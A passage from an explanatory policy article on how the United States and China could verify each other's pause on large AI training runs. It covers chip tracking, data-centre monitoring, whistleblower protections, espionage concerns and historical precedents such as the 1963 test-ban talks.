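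These methods would need Beijing's consent to install equipment in Chinese data centres, and most are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that developers could get around the devices and chip features until much more research is done. MIRI's researchers think secure versions built into chips would take another two to five years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic between a data centre and the outside world without relying on a processor that both countries trust. This could provide evidence about declared computing work, but it does not address hidden data centres.

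Better access also makes spying easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an American-Chinese agreement under which developers must declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors checking a declaration might learn where a country's computing bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A government that feared this would limit access, and the other side would then grow more suspicious and ask for more. Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can see exactly what information leaves the site, but considers this approach unproven against a determined state.

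Inspectors would also need to detect a banned training run before it finished. A model takes up little space compared with the data centre that trained it, and people can copy it quickly. If inspectors discovered the run only afterwards, they could report the violation but could not easily undo it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on AI can reveal things that satellites and chip records would miss, including hidden sites and research that uses little computing power. Such research requires rare skills. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to it, so inspectors could interview a useful share of them.

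*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It recommends guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. But a secret project with only a few loyal staff might never produce a whistleblower, and staff could lie in interviews.

Inspectors would need Beijing's permission to interview researchers in China. A whistleblower could contact a foreign government without permission, but at great personal risk. In 2023 the legislature widened the Counter-Espionage Law beyond formal state secrets to other documents and data related to national security, so a researcher who reported a hidden training run could easily face prosecution. Travel curbs on AI specialists also make it harder for potential witnesses to leave. Beijing would have to exempt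 reports to inspectors from these laws, and researchers would have to trust the exemption.

### Why China is a hard case, and what helps

Outsiders probably know least about Chinese-made chips. Governments can trace Nvidia chips through the company and its suppliers, but Huawei and other domestic producers sell mainly inside China. Outsiders could estimate these producers' output from imported equipment and factory capacity, but a reliable count would require access to the factories. Security features built into the chips would not remove the doubt, because the US and Chinese governments would each hesitate to trust the other country's chips.

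Military and other state computing is another gap in what outsiders could check. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by an intelligence company and an American non-profit, maps AI data centres in China and examines their military links. Outsiders can find some of these sites, but Beijing would be very reluctant to let inspectors in. It could offer to declare military clusters and keep them switched off. This would reveal less than letting outsiders monitor the clusters' work, but the military would probably object if it relied on them.

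Checks inside China would also miss training on chips that Chinese companies use abroad. And an early report of success could be wrong. After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, hidden mining returned within months.

In other ways China is easier to check than most countries. Few developers do its frontier work, so a fairly small team of inspectors could watch the main sites and talk to the leading staff. An analyst at Strider told SpaceNews that China's AI data centres are clustered in certain regions, which would shorten inspectors' journeys.

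The state also oversees much of the infrastructure. If Beijing gave inspectors its energy reviews, grid records and chip approvals, they could compare these with what developers declared. This would work well against a company cheating both governments. It would be much less useful against a secret Chinese state project, because the state could alter the records or leave the project out of them. Foreign intelligence and chip sales records would then matter more than anything Beijing provided.

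### How China could check an American halt

China would have similar doubts about an American halt. During Anthropic's delay in November, other research continued, so the company's data centres probably looked much the same from above. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could confirm that a halt was real, but Beijing has little reason to trust people the company invited.

American openness would help Chinese analysts check a halt in the United States. They can read building permits, company accounts and press investigations of AI developers, and American employees can speak to journalists with less risk than Chinese employees can. Epoch AI also publishes maps of American data centres. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together might provide significant computing power.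 Even at a site it has studied thoroughly, it may not know which company uses the chips.

The United States also has far more AI chips than China, spread across more data centres, so it would have more places to hide a training run and Chinese inspectors would have more to check. American intelligence agencies might use some of the same commercial data centres, in which case the US government would be as protective of them as the Chinese government is of its own.

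American officials already worry about Chinese access to such places. In 2024 they closed a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared surveillance, according to Shah and Feldman (2026). Under MIRI's treaty they would have to admit Chinese government inspectors to the country's most valuable data centres. Governments have made private companies accept international checks before. In 1998 Congress passed a law requiring American companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections of chemical plants. China has also joined that convention and accepts international nuclear inspectors at some civilian sites.

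Researchers have done little work on how the United States and China would check each other. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the problem out of their analysis. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) brought Chinese and Western scholars together to study it. The paper discusses oversight by people, technical proofs and monitoring built into infrastructure, and concludes that practical arrangements need more research and testing. Equipment that both countries had helped to develop would be easier for both to trust.

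American developers want something similar. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Their letter called for international coordination in building these tools (Fortune, 2026).

Better tools would reduce the doubt on both sides but never remove it, and each government would have to decide how much it could accept. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two countries never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. A first AI agreement might make a similar compromise by covering only the largest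 training runs and leaving out the smaller experiments and post-training that are hardest to detect.
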